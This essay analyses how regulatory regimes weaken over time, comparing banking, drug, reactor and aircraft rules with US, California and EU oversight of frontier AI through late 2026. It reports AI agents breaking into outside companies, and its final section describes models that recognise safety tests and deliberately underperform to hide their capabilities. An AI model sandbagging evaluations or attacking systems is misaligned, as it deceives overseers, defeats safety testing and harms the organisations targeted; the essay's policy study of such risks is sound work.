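In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. Some critics suspected him of the motive Stigler described, since an expensive licence could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Congress did not create the agency.

Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) recounts that President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act to make developers of sufficiently powerful AI systems share safety test results with the government before release. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The order gave officials information but no general power to stop a release.

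President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. He had promised this during his campaign, arguing that the order held back innovation. Doubts about the rule therefore explain its end better than any particular act of lobbying, although some of his supporters in the technology industry also wanted it revoked. The order was also easier to remove than Glass–Steagall, which Congress spent years trying to rewrite, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature.

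Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer who contributed to Trump's AI strategy, describes how some officials and their outside allies played down the risks of frontier AI and thought state transparency laws were the greater threat. A draft order that leaked in late 2025 called the risk of an AI catastrophe a "purely speculative suspicion".

OpenAI's position changed as well. It opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.

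### California's vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a way to shut down their models. It would also have made them more clearly liable for harm. Several of the largest developers fought it fiercely, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

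Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a serious objection to any threshold based on size. So far the evidence goes against it, since the break-ins of 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers. But smaller developers may have had incidents that nobody noticed, so the question isn't settled. The companies' lobbying and Newsom's own doubts both favoured a veto, and it is unclear which mattered more.

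In 2025 the legislature tried again with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Before the bill passed, lawmakers removed a requirement for outside evaluation, according to CSIS. The California State Assembly (2025) said in its September analysis that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns". This explanation from the legislature itself is better evidence of industry influence than exists for the veto.

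Lawmakers also weakened the bill in smaller ways. According to an Assembly analysis from July, the bill protected whistleblowers who were employees or contractors, and it let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The final law protects only employees, and it has the state's technology department recommend new definitions to the legislature. Lawmakers will therefore have to pass a bill for each change, which makes drift more likely.

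SB 53's fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum for such a developer is 3% of revenue. By Becker's reasoning, a fine of $1 million would deter few developers from breaking a rule that cost them much more to follow, although they may also care about their reputation and lawsuits.

Even so, SB 53 made the law stricter, because California had no comparable duties before. Opponents weakened the bill but did not stop it, and developers began to comply with its requirements in 2026.

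### Colorado's law and federal preemption

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Businesses complained about its cost, and the governor had doubts about it when he signed it. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had challenged the law in court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

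Colorado's law, like the EU's high-risk rules, regulated uses of AI, so replacing it did little to reduce frontier developers' safety duties. But the episode shows that the federal government was willing to go to court against a state's AI law.

The federal government also tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so he needed judges or Congress to agree. By June 2026 members of both parties were circulating a draft bill that would create federal rules and temporarily preempt certain state laws.

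If Congress had passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, developers would have had no binding safety rules at either the state or federal level, because the moratorium offered no federal safety standard to replace the state laws. Companies do have a fair argument that one national standard would be cheaper to follow than fifty state ones.

### Spending on lobbying and elections

Meanwhile, developers were spending more on politics. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The sums for elections were far larger. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stricter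 rules.

Some of this money came from supporters of stricter regulation, but the side that favours light regulation had much more. The figures show how much each side spent, not what the spending achieved, and nobody has measured its effects for AI the way Lambert did for banks. The best evidence of influence comes from particular decisions where the public knows who asked for what, and when.

### The testing order of May and June 2026

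One such decision concerned a voluntary testing programme. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from general release. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street executives to warn them about it. White House officials then drafted an order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release.

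According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), some officials had publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI". The draft was much weaker, since it imposed no penalties and stated that nothing in it authorised compulsory licensing.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand, when some technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had contacted him. They argued that companies would feel compelled to wait for clearance whatever the order said. Sacks added that the reviews might delay even small updates and that a later administration could use them against companies. Officials replied that the reviews would cover only new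 frontier models and that a later president could write a new order anyway.

The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the draft order, while other companies wanted to cut the review period to 14 days. Sacks had initially indicated that he could accept the draft.

Trump said he postponed the signing because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Binkley, Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He had long held this view, which may be why the calls worked. But the draft had reached its signing day anyway, and no new evidence about China emerged that morning, so lobbying is the most likely cause of the postponement. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, found it striking that even a plan without enforcement, drafted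 in consultation with industry, did not survive Silicon Valley's objections.

The victory lasted 12 days, until 2 June, when Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), without a ceremony. The main change was that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. If a developer releases a major model every four months, a 90-day review would take up three-quarters of the time between releases, and a 30-day review a quarter. The shorter period would delay developers less, but it also leaves the government less time to find dangerous capabilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them.

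The final text of the order still says that it may not be read as creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The May draft contained almost the same words, so the companies did not win this provision through their calls.

The programme may still have become stricter in practice than its text requires. Later in June, the Hyperdimensional essayist wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and that OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT 5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He called this "de facto" licensing and complained that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get permission.

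If he is right, Sacks's warning that a voluntary system would become compulsory was partly correct. The system also differs from the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks, which the SEC's chairman said was weak because firms were free to leave. However, informal pressure is a poor basis for lasting oversight because officials can drop it as quickly as they applied it. Without published criteria, outsiders also can't tell whether officials are being strict, lenient or arbitrary. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, worried that the order gave the head of the National Security Agency wide discretion, which the government could use against companies it was fighting with. At the time, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

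The administration also considered handing oversight to the industry. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a stalled draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier developers.

### Laws and promises after the break-ins

After hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

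California's governor signed two laws on outside checks that month. SB 813 creates a system for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The laws prepare for an audit regime, but neither yet requires developers to submit their models to these bodies.

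Lawmakers introduced the bills for both laws in 2025, before the break-ins, though the incidents may have made them easier to pass and sign. Illinois's SB 315 also has earlier origins. CalMatters describes the frontier AI laws of Illinois and New York as similar to SB 53, and California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026) traces this wave of state laws to Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025, before any of the break-ins.

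The incidents more clearly influenced Newsom's next step. "After that Hugging Face incident weeks ago, we were on this," he told Politico. On 18 September he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which lists the agents' attacks among its reasons. He gave officials until May 2027 to publish the requirements for verification organizations and until December 2027 to carry out the auditor law. He also asked for advice by mid-November on several stricter measures, including compulsory outside verification and a "kill switch", which both resemble parts of the bill he had vetoed.

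Unlike in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, lawmakers and the public could now point to actual attacks, and some developers were themselves asking for outside checks. Newsom also had a political reason to contrast himself with Trump, since he is widely expected to run for president, but he had ambitions in 2024 as well.

The federal response remained voluntary. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Requiring an external auditor would go further than federal policy did before the summer, and the timing suggests that the incidents contributed to the change. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings without breaking any law.

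In November's elections Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is some evidence that a diffuse public can become organised enough to matter, as Coffee expects after a crash. But a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on licences or audits. The new Congress will not sit until January, and senior Democrats already disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI.

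### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom published the advice he had asked for on 18 November, in an 85-page report. It drew on four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of *Regulatory Markets*. The main proposals go further than both earlier California bills:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Compulsory audits | None | Compulsory testing during training, development and deployment |
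| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No requirement | Developer must be able to shut its model down, and the state can order it to |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 48 hours |
| Safety standards | Written by the developer | Written by the developer | Baseline set by the state |

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents California's plan as an alternative to Washington's voluntary approach. The state would license the verifiers rather than the models, and could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. Like Anthropic's private draft of a federal bill, the plan combines audits with an emergency power of prohibition. The governor's summary describes a power to order an immediate shutdown.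 If lawmakers granted that power, officials would not need a judge's approval in advance.

The shutdown power is meant for cases where a developer cannot or will not contain a dangerous system. It would do little to stop a model whose weights are already public, since anyone can run a copy. Switching off a widely used model could also disrupt the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Officials might therefore hesitate to use the power on a large developer, as bank regulators hesitated to close many thrifts at once.

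The report's proposals would also make up for some of what SB 53 lost. They include whistleblower protection for contractors, which was in the bill in July 2025, and for former employees. According to CalMatters, the report also suggests that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire their own. This was one of the changes made in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

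Another proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap the practice if it created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a page from a campaign for an immediate cap, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign fears that by the time the danger is clear, it will be too late. Waiting would avoid restricting useful research before there is evidence of harm, but it relies on officials acting when developers have most to lose, which supervisors of American banks repeatedly failed to do.

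Anthropic responded favourably to the report. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the report moved the conversation on independent evaluation forward. Before joining the company, Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose 2025 report SB 53 built on. He also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to apply SB 53. The expert group's recommendations led to new duties for developers, including his future employer, so this isn't evidence of capture. But few people know frontier AI well enough to design rules for it, and many of them work for developers or soon will.

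None of the November proposals is law yet. Later that month, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). In remarks broadcast by the radio station KALW, he said his successor would probably finish the work anyway, but five or six months later (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

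By 1 December that deadline looked unrealistic. Newsom instead promised an executive order for the following week to help agencies prepare for laws that had not yet been passed. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but the new legislature would not be sworn in until 7 December (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to call any special session. He has promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law, and described Newsom's report as a starting point. If the bills move through an ordinary session, developers will have months to seek amendments, as opponents of SB 53 did in 2025.

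### A company's pledge and the chip licences

Developers have also loosened rules they wrote for themselves. Under its earlier safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

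That argument may be right, and it supports rules that bind every developer. But it applied just as well when Anthropic first made the promise, so competition seems to have made the company less willing to accept the drawbacks of keeping it. Anthropic was free to rewrite its own policy without lobbying a regulator or getting a law amended.

Exporting advanced AI chips, by contrast, does require a government licence. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which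 are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials made licences much easier to get. The number of approvals overstates the practical effect, because none of the chips had been shipped by May and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China.

In November, less than a year after lobbying had eased the licences, a public scandal led the administration to tighten the controls again. The scandal concerned Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Members of both parties demanded stricter controls, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese companies get advanced chips.

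## What the cases share and where they differ

For each of nine regimes, the table shows the time from the year lawmakers or officials adopted a rule to the year they first gave major relief from it. The US government eased its chip export licences and tightened the controls again within a year, whereas the Federal Reserve first loosened the Glass–Steagall barrier between banks and securities firms after 54 years.

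| Rule | Strongest pressure | How it first weakened | Years to first major relief | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass–Steagall separation of banking | Regulators' loss of confidence | Reinterpretation | 54 (1933–1987) | Nothing |
| Capital requirement for thrifts | Economic shock | Lower requirement, then looser accounting and forbearance | At most 46 (1934–1980) | Laws of 1989 and 1991 |
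| Proof that new drugs work | Demands from patients | Exception for serious illnesses | 30 (1962–1992) | Partly, a law that sped up withdrawals |
| Federal oversight of reactors | Industry complaints and a threatened budget cut | Lighter inspections | 26 (1974–2000) | Nothing |
| Federal checks on aircraft | Officials' confidence in manufacturers' own checks | Delegation | Unclear | Partly, the law of 2020 |
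| Auditor's report on internal controls | Industry demands | Delay, then exemption | 1 (2002–2003) | Nothing |
| Dodd–Frank's $50 billion threshold | Industry demands | Higher threshold | 8 (2010–2018) | Nothing |
| Federal reporting duty for AI developers | A new president's loss of confidence | Revocation | 2 (2023–2025) | Only voluntary testing |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Late standards, then industry demands | Delay | 2 (2024–2026) | Nothing yet, but the duties are due in 2027 and 2028 |

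The table leaves out the SEC's programme for investment banks, which offered lighter capital rules from its first day, and California's SB 1047, which never became law.

Several of the intervals depend on what counts as major relief. The reactor figure starts with the founding of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and would be 51 years instead of 26 if the executive order of 2025 were counted as the first major relief. The smallest companies got their first delay of the auditor's report within about a year, but waited eight years for a permanent exemption. The thrift figure is an upper limit because the capital rule was based on insured deposits, and Congress created the thrifts' insurer in 1934, according to the FDIC. Aircraft have no figure because the FAA already relied on manufacturers' employees before it expanded the practice in 2005.

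### Repeal was the exception

Five of the nine regimes first weakened through an exemption, a delay or a reinterpretation. Three others weakened through a lower requirement, lighter inspections or delegation. Only the reporting duty for AI developers was revoked outright as a first step, which took a single signature.

Repeal by Congress needs political conditions that seldom coincide. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) catalogues major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and finds that repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long period in the minority. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995, for instance, the model estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity roughly tripled the chance of repeal. Unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous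 decade.

The 1999 repeal of Glass–Steagall fits this account, and Ragusa and Birkhead give it as an example. But the Federal Reserve had already reinterpreted the law in 1987, which needed only three votes on a board of five. In 1990, nine years before Congress voted for repeal, George Kaufman and Larry Mote described the law's fate as "Repeal by Regulatory and Judicial Reinterpretation" in the title of an article cited by the FDIC.

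Legislators can also leave the decision to someone else. *Dismantling public policy*, by Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, includes cases of this "arena shifting" and of cuts "by default", where a benefit shrinks because nobody adjusts it. Congress let the Federal Reserve choose how strictly to treat banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and tied the audit exemption to terms the SEC defines. In both cases the agency later relaxed the requirements further without needing a vote in Congress.

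### Temporary relief often lasted longer than planned

Congress authorised net worth certificates for weak thrifts in 1982 with an end date, which it changed five times between October 1985 and August 1987, according to the notes to the *Garn-St Germain Depository Institutions Act of 1982*. Some of the extensions came late. *Public Law 99-278* (1986) came nine days after the authority had run out and added three months. *Public Law 99-400* (1986) came six weeks after the new end date and added two more. The last extension ran to October 1991, though GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1988) found that the Bank Board had not restarted its programme.

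The delays to the auditor's report for small companies and to Colorado's AI law also ran past their original end dates. The main exception is the relief that large banks received from the leverage ratio in 2020, which ended on its original date.

When the leverage relief ended, banks went back to a rule they had followed a year earlier. For small companies, which had never had to get the auditor's report, the end of relief would have meant a new expense. For the many thrifts that could not meet a capital standard based on honest accounting, it would have meant closure. As with small companies and the auditor's report, no company has yet had to comply with the EU's high-risk duties, which makes another postponement more likely.

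### Disasters and tighter rules

Officials mostly restored rules after visible harm. Congress acted after hundreds of thrifts had failed and after two Boeing aircraft had crashed, and California's governor sought stricter AI rules after AI agents had broken into outside companies. But lawmakers sometimes act on a forecast or a trial result. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 became law without an AI catastrophe, and Congress made it easier to withdraw drugs approved on early evidence while the FDA was struggling to remove one that had failed its trial.

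Several disasters and near misses changed little. Congress did not restore Glass–Steagall after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators proposed tougher capital rules after Silicon Valley Bank failed, but later withdrew them. Even after the hole was found in the Davis-Besse reactor, the NRC did not follow GAO's recommendation to look for early signs of decline in how companies ran their plants.

Lawmakers can also strengthen oversight in some ways while weakening it in others. The FDIC notes that bank and thrift regulators gained significant new supervisory powers at nearly the same time as deregulation. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in the same law that banned some AI-generated sexual images.

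### Rules that firms could not meet and rules that seemed unnecessary

Thrifts could not meet their capital requirement in 1981 because rising interest rates had destroyed their capital. The requirement had not faced a comparable shock before. In the 45 years before 1980, 143 thrifts failed at a cost of $306 million to their insurer. In the next three years, 118 failed at a cost of about $3.5 billion, according to the FDIC. The requirement's long survival before 1980 is therefore weak evidence that it was durable.

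By contrast, the banks that won relief from Dodd–Frank in 2018 could afford to comply. So could Boeing when Congress expanded delegation that year, after a long period with few accidents. Lawmakers gave relief in these cases because they thought the rules did too little good, which is harder to check than whether a firm has run out of capital. The thrifts' growing insolvencies showed within two or three years that forbearance was not working. The 2018 bank law seemed harmless for almost five years, until rising interest rates exposed Silicon Valley Bank's losses.

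Relief granted in an emergency was also more likely to have an end date. The net worth certificates and the 2020 leverage relief had one, so officials had to decide whether to continue them. The Federal Reserve's reading of Glass–Steagall, the higher Dodd–Frank threshold and the expanded delegation to Boeing had no end date.

Later evidence supports some of the decisions to relax oversight. The programmes for farm banks did little damage, research eased the worry that banks would sell bad securities to their customers, and companies exempted from the auditor's report in 2020 have not shown measurably worse accounts. The evidence counts against forbearance for thrifts and against the claim that banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size posed no danger to the system. There is not yet enough evidence to judge the EU's delay, the new reactor rules or the FDA's acceptance of a single trial.

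The regulatory relief that worked had tight limits. Only farm banks with assets of $100 million or less could join the 1987 programme. The Federal Reserve initially capped the new securities business at 5% of a subsidiary's revenue, and the 2020 audit exemption covered companies with revenue below $100 million. But insolvent thrifts could grow quickly, and Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size before its first supervisory stress test. Limits on growth and size are a plausible reason for the difference in outcomes, but with so few cases it could be a coincidence.

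### Why nine known cases can mislead

All nine regimes are known for having weakened, so a feature they share need not have caused the weakening. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example from economic development. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, noticed that all of them repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. When Geddes added slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, the figure fell to 7%, and more repression went with slightly lower growth.

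The evidence on lobbying could mislead in the same way. Firms asked for relief in most of the nine cases, but firms presumably also ask for relief from rules that never weaken. To find out whether lobbying matters, a researcher has to study those rules too. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case selection, argues that even researchers who do not want to generalise beyond their own cases should worry about this problem.

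*Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2016) examined 47 reforms of 19 European environmental laws that governments or the European Commission had openly named for cuts. Sixteen of the laws became weaker in some respect, mostly through changes to individual provisions rather than to the law as a whole. But weakening was less common overall than either strengthening or no change. The Bathing Water Directive lost 26 provisions and gained 10, while the rules on waste shipments lost four and gained 30.

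Politicians wanted to cut these laws, so weakening may be even rarer among laws in general. The count also gives trivial and major changes the same weight and leaves out enforcement, where much of the weakening in the American cases happened.

The dates in the table can also make it seem that rules now weaken faster, because the table includes only rules that have already weakened. All four rules adopted since 2000 weakened within eight years, while Glass–Steagall, the drug law and reactor oversight lasted at least 26. A rule adopted in 2010 that first weakens in 2040 can't be in the table yet.

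Suppose governments adopted 60 rules in 1960 and another 60 in 2016, and officials loosened one rule from each group every year. By 2026 they would have loosened all 60 of the older rules, after an average of 30.5 years, and ten of the newer ones, after an average of 5.5. Anyone who looked only at the loosened rules would conclude that rules had become much less durable, even though officials loosened both groups at the same pace.

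Most of the cases are also American. Gravey et al. (2019) describe how American support for new environmental policies weakened after 1990, while Europe caught up and in many respects went further. American institutions may explain why repeal was so rare. Bills are hard to pass in Congress, which gives firms a reason to seek relief from agencies instead. In a parliamentary system, a government with a secure majority can repeal a law more easily and may have less need to weaken it by quieter methods.

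Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened under the stricter rule. GAO followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules in December 1982. By September 1986, 77 had closed, merged or reorganised, 80 were still insolvent, and 65 had positive net worth again. Closing all 222 at once would therefore have shut some firms that could recover. But 445 thrifts were insolvent by September 1986, so at least 365 had become insolvent since 1982. Some of those insolvencies came from falling property prices and some from competition with thrifts that should have closed, but these totals don't show how many had each cause.

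### How to compare many regimes

A better comparison would start from a list of regimes chosen without regard to whether they weakened, such as every federal law that requires a licence for a dangerous activity. *Using Event History Analysis in Historical Research* notes that a single case is best for showing that something exists and perhaps less useful for explaining its causes.

Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that a very small random sample can be badly unrepresentative, so choosing a few regimes from the list at random would not be enough. If one regime in ten weakens because of an economic shock, a random sample of nine has a 39% chance of including none of these. A researcher could reduce this problem by grouping the regimes by industry and decade and sampling from each group.

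Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can account for rules that have not weakened yet. For each year of a rule's life, it divides the number of rules loosened that year by the number still intact when the year began. In the example of the two groups of 60, each has 51 intact rules at the start of its tenth year and loses one during that year. The risk of loosening that year is therefore about 2% in both groups, so the newer rules no longer falsely appear less durable.

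LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* applies this method to landmark American laws passed between 1951 and 2006. The risk that Congress would repeal at least one provision rose for about ten years after a law passed and then declined. Congress eased Dodd–Frank close to that peak. But the study counted only formal repeals, so it would have missed the Federal Reserve's reinterpretation of Glass–Steagall.

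To learn what a stricter rule would have done, researchers need more than larger samples. They need comparisons like the one between federal and state bank examiners who took turns at the same banks, or between companies just above and just below a threshold. They could also compare American states that loosened similar rules in different years.

The main obstacle is a lack of records. No official list of repeals existed, so Ragusa and Birkhead compiled one from old newspapers and reference books. Dagher found little data on changes in financial regulation because regulation is hard to quantify. Forbearance would be even harder to count, since a regulator who decides not to enforce a rule may never announce it.

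## How a licence or audit regime for frontier AI could weaken, and what might protect it

Neither the United States nor the EU licenses frontier AI models, so nobody has seen how such licences weaken. The history of other industries and the voluntary audits that developers accepted in 2026 suggest how it might happen, but most of the argument is inference.

### A licence decision under pressure

Suppose a regulator learns of a flaw in a widely used AI model it has licensed. Suspending the licence until the developer fixes the flaw would cost the economy $2 billion. The regulator thinks leaving the model in use carries a 1% chance of $300 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $3 billion, so it suspends the licence.

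In a recession, the same suspension might cost $5 billion, because the developer could default on its debts and its customers could not afford a replacement. The regulator would then leave the model in use, although the flaw is just as dangerous. It would also leave the model in use if, after several years without serious harm, it put the chance of harm at only 0.5%, since the expected loss would be $1.5 billion. In both cases the regime becomes less strict without any change in the law or the regulator's method.

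Either decision could be correct. If the $5 billion estimate is accurate, suspension would do more harm than good on these figures. The lower probability is harder to defend, because years without an incident provide very little evidence about a newly discovered flaw.

A developer could also get the decision it wants without a change in the law, by disputing the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the developer's tests suggest a 0.5% chance of harm and an outside evaluator's suggest 1.5%, the expected loss is $1.5 billion by the first estimate and $4.5 billion by the second, and the decision depends on whose tests the regulator believes. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, and the developer will usually know most about its own model.

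### What a fall in AI shares would do

Investors were already nervous about AI in late 2026. In early November, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 4.4% after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. On 4 December, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and Semafor had reported that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing. These falls show how much investors' confidence depends on a few companies, though neither amounts to a crash.

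Those companies also depend on each other. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that OpenAI had signed more than $1 trillion of deals with other companies, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. If a regulator suspended OpenAI's main model, the lost revenue could hurt Oracle, Microsoft and their lenders. Because developers have made similar bets on data centres, several could be in trouble at once, as in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model of banks.

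A government might then help developers by relaxing safety rules. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* uses law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for help that voters seldom notice, such as tax relief or exemptions from the law. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. Weeks later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession". A developer facing suspension could make the same argument, although both remarks were about investment and are not evidence of a plan to relax safety rules.

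Critics of the industry disagree about how far the damage from a crash would spread. The Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies are not like banks and that their collapse would not cause comparable contagion. The law scholar Asad Ramzanali expects a crash to cause bankruptcies and job losses far beyond the industry, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. He would force companies to choose between developing AI software and owning data centres, much as Glass–Steagall separated commercial and investment banks. But he would still let software developers and data centre owners trade with each other, so Oracle could lose just as much if OpenAI could not pay.

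A crash might instead make strict rules easier to pass. Developers and their investors would have less money for lobbying and elections, and politicians would gain less by being seen with them. Rescuing an unpopular industry would also be politically risky. Coffee's theory predicts that public anger after a crash leads to reform.

Third, a crash could discredit the people who want strict rules. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that advocates of AI safety policy have won attention by predicting faster progress than most people expected. If share prices collapsed, opponents could say the danger had always been hype. He thinks progress would continue, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power. Oversight could therefore lose support while the models kept improving. A crash would also weaken the case for subsidising AI and encourage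 populist attacks on the industry, which might produce strict rules with little connection to catastrophic risk.

Leicht was writing soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. Since then, AI agents have broken into real companies, so the case for oversight no longer rests only on forecasts. His argument still applies to dangers that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI-designed pathogen.

The effect of a crash on the rules probably depends on its stage. Regulators have most reason to spare companies that are weak but still operating, as with the thrifts of 1982. Once several have failed, regulators have less to protect, and lawmakers may tighten the rules, as Congress did in 1989.

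### Thresholds and tests that go out of date

Officials may also lose confidence in AI rules for good reasons. The computing thresholds in many rules, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ in President Biden's revoked order, can go out of date. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such thresholds assume models improve mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

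Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and has it answer immediately. Another uses only 5 × 10²⁴ but lets its model work on each problem for an hour. The second model might be better at finding security flaws, yet only the first exceeds the EU threshold. The Commission can classify the second as risky by a separate decision, but only if it knows the model exists. Caputo warns that finding out about such models will become harder if many more companies can build frontier models.

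In January 2025, researchers disagreed about whether more pretraining had stopped improving models. But a threshold can miss dangerous models even if larger training runs still improve them, as long as other methods do too.

Safety tests have a similar problem. Beth Barnes founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she and other researchers warned that policymakers might be relying on tests that did not yet exist. Tests have since improved, but models have also become more capable. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that some models recognise when someone is testing them and deliberately do worse, which hides what they can do.

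Suppose a test catches 18 of every 20 dangerous models. If a new generation of models can detect the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only nine of every 20. The published results would make the models look safer than before. An official would have good reason to stop trusting this test, but the models would still need testing.

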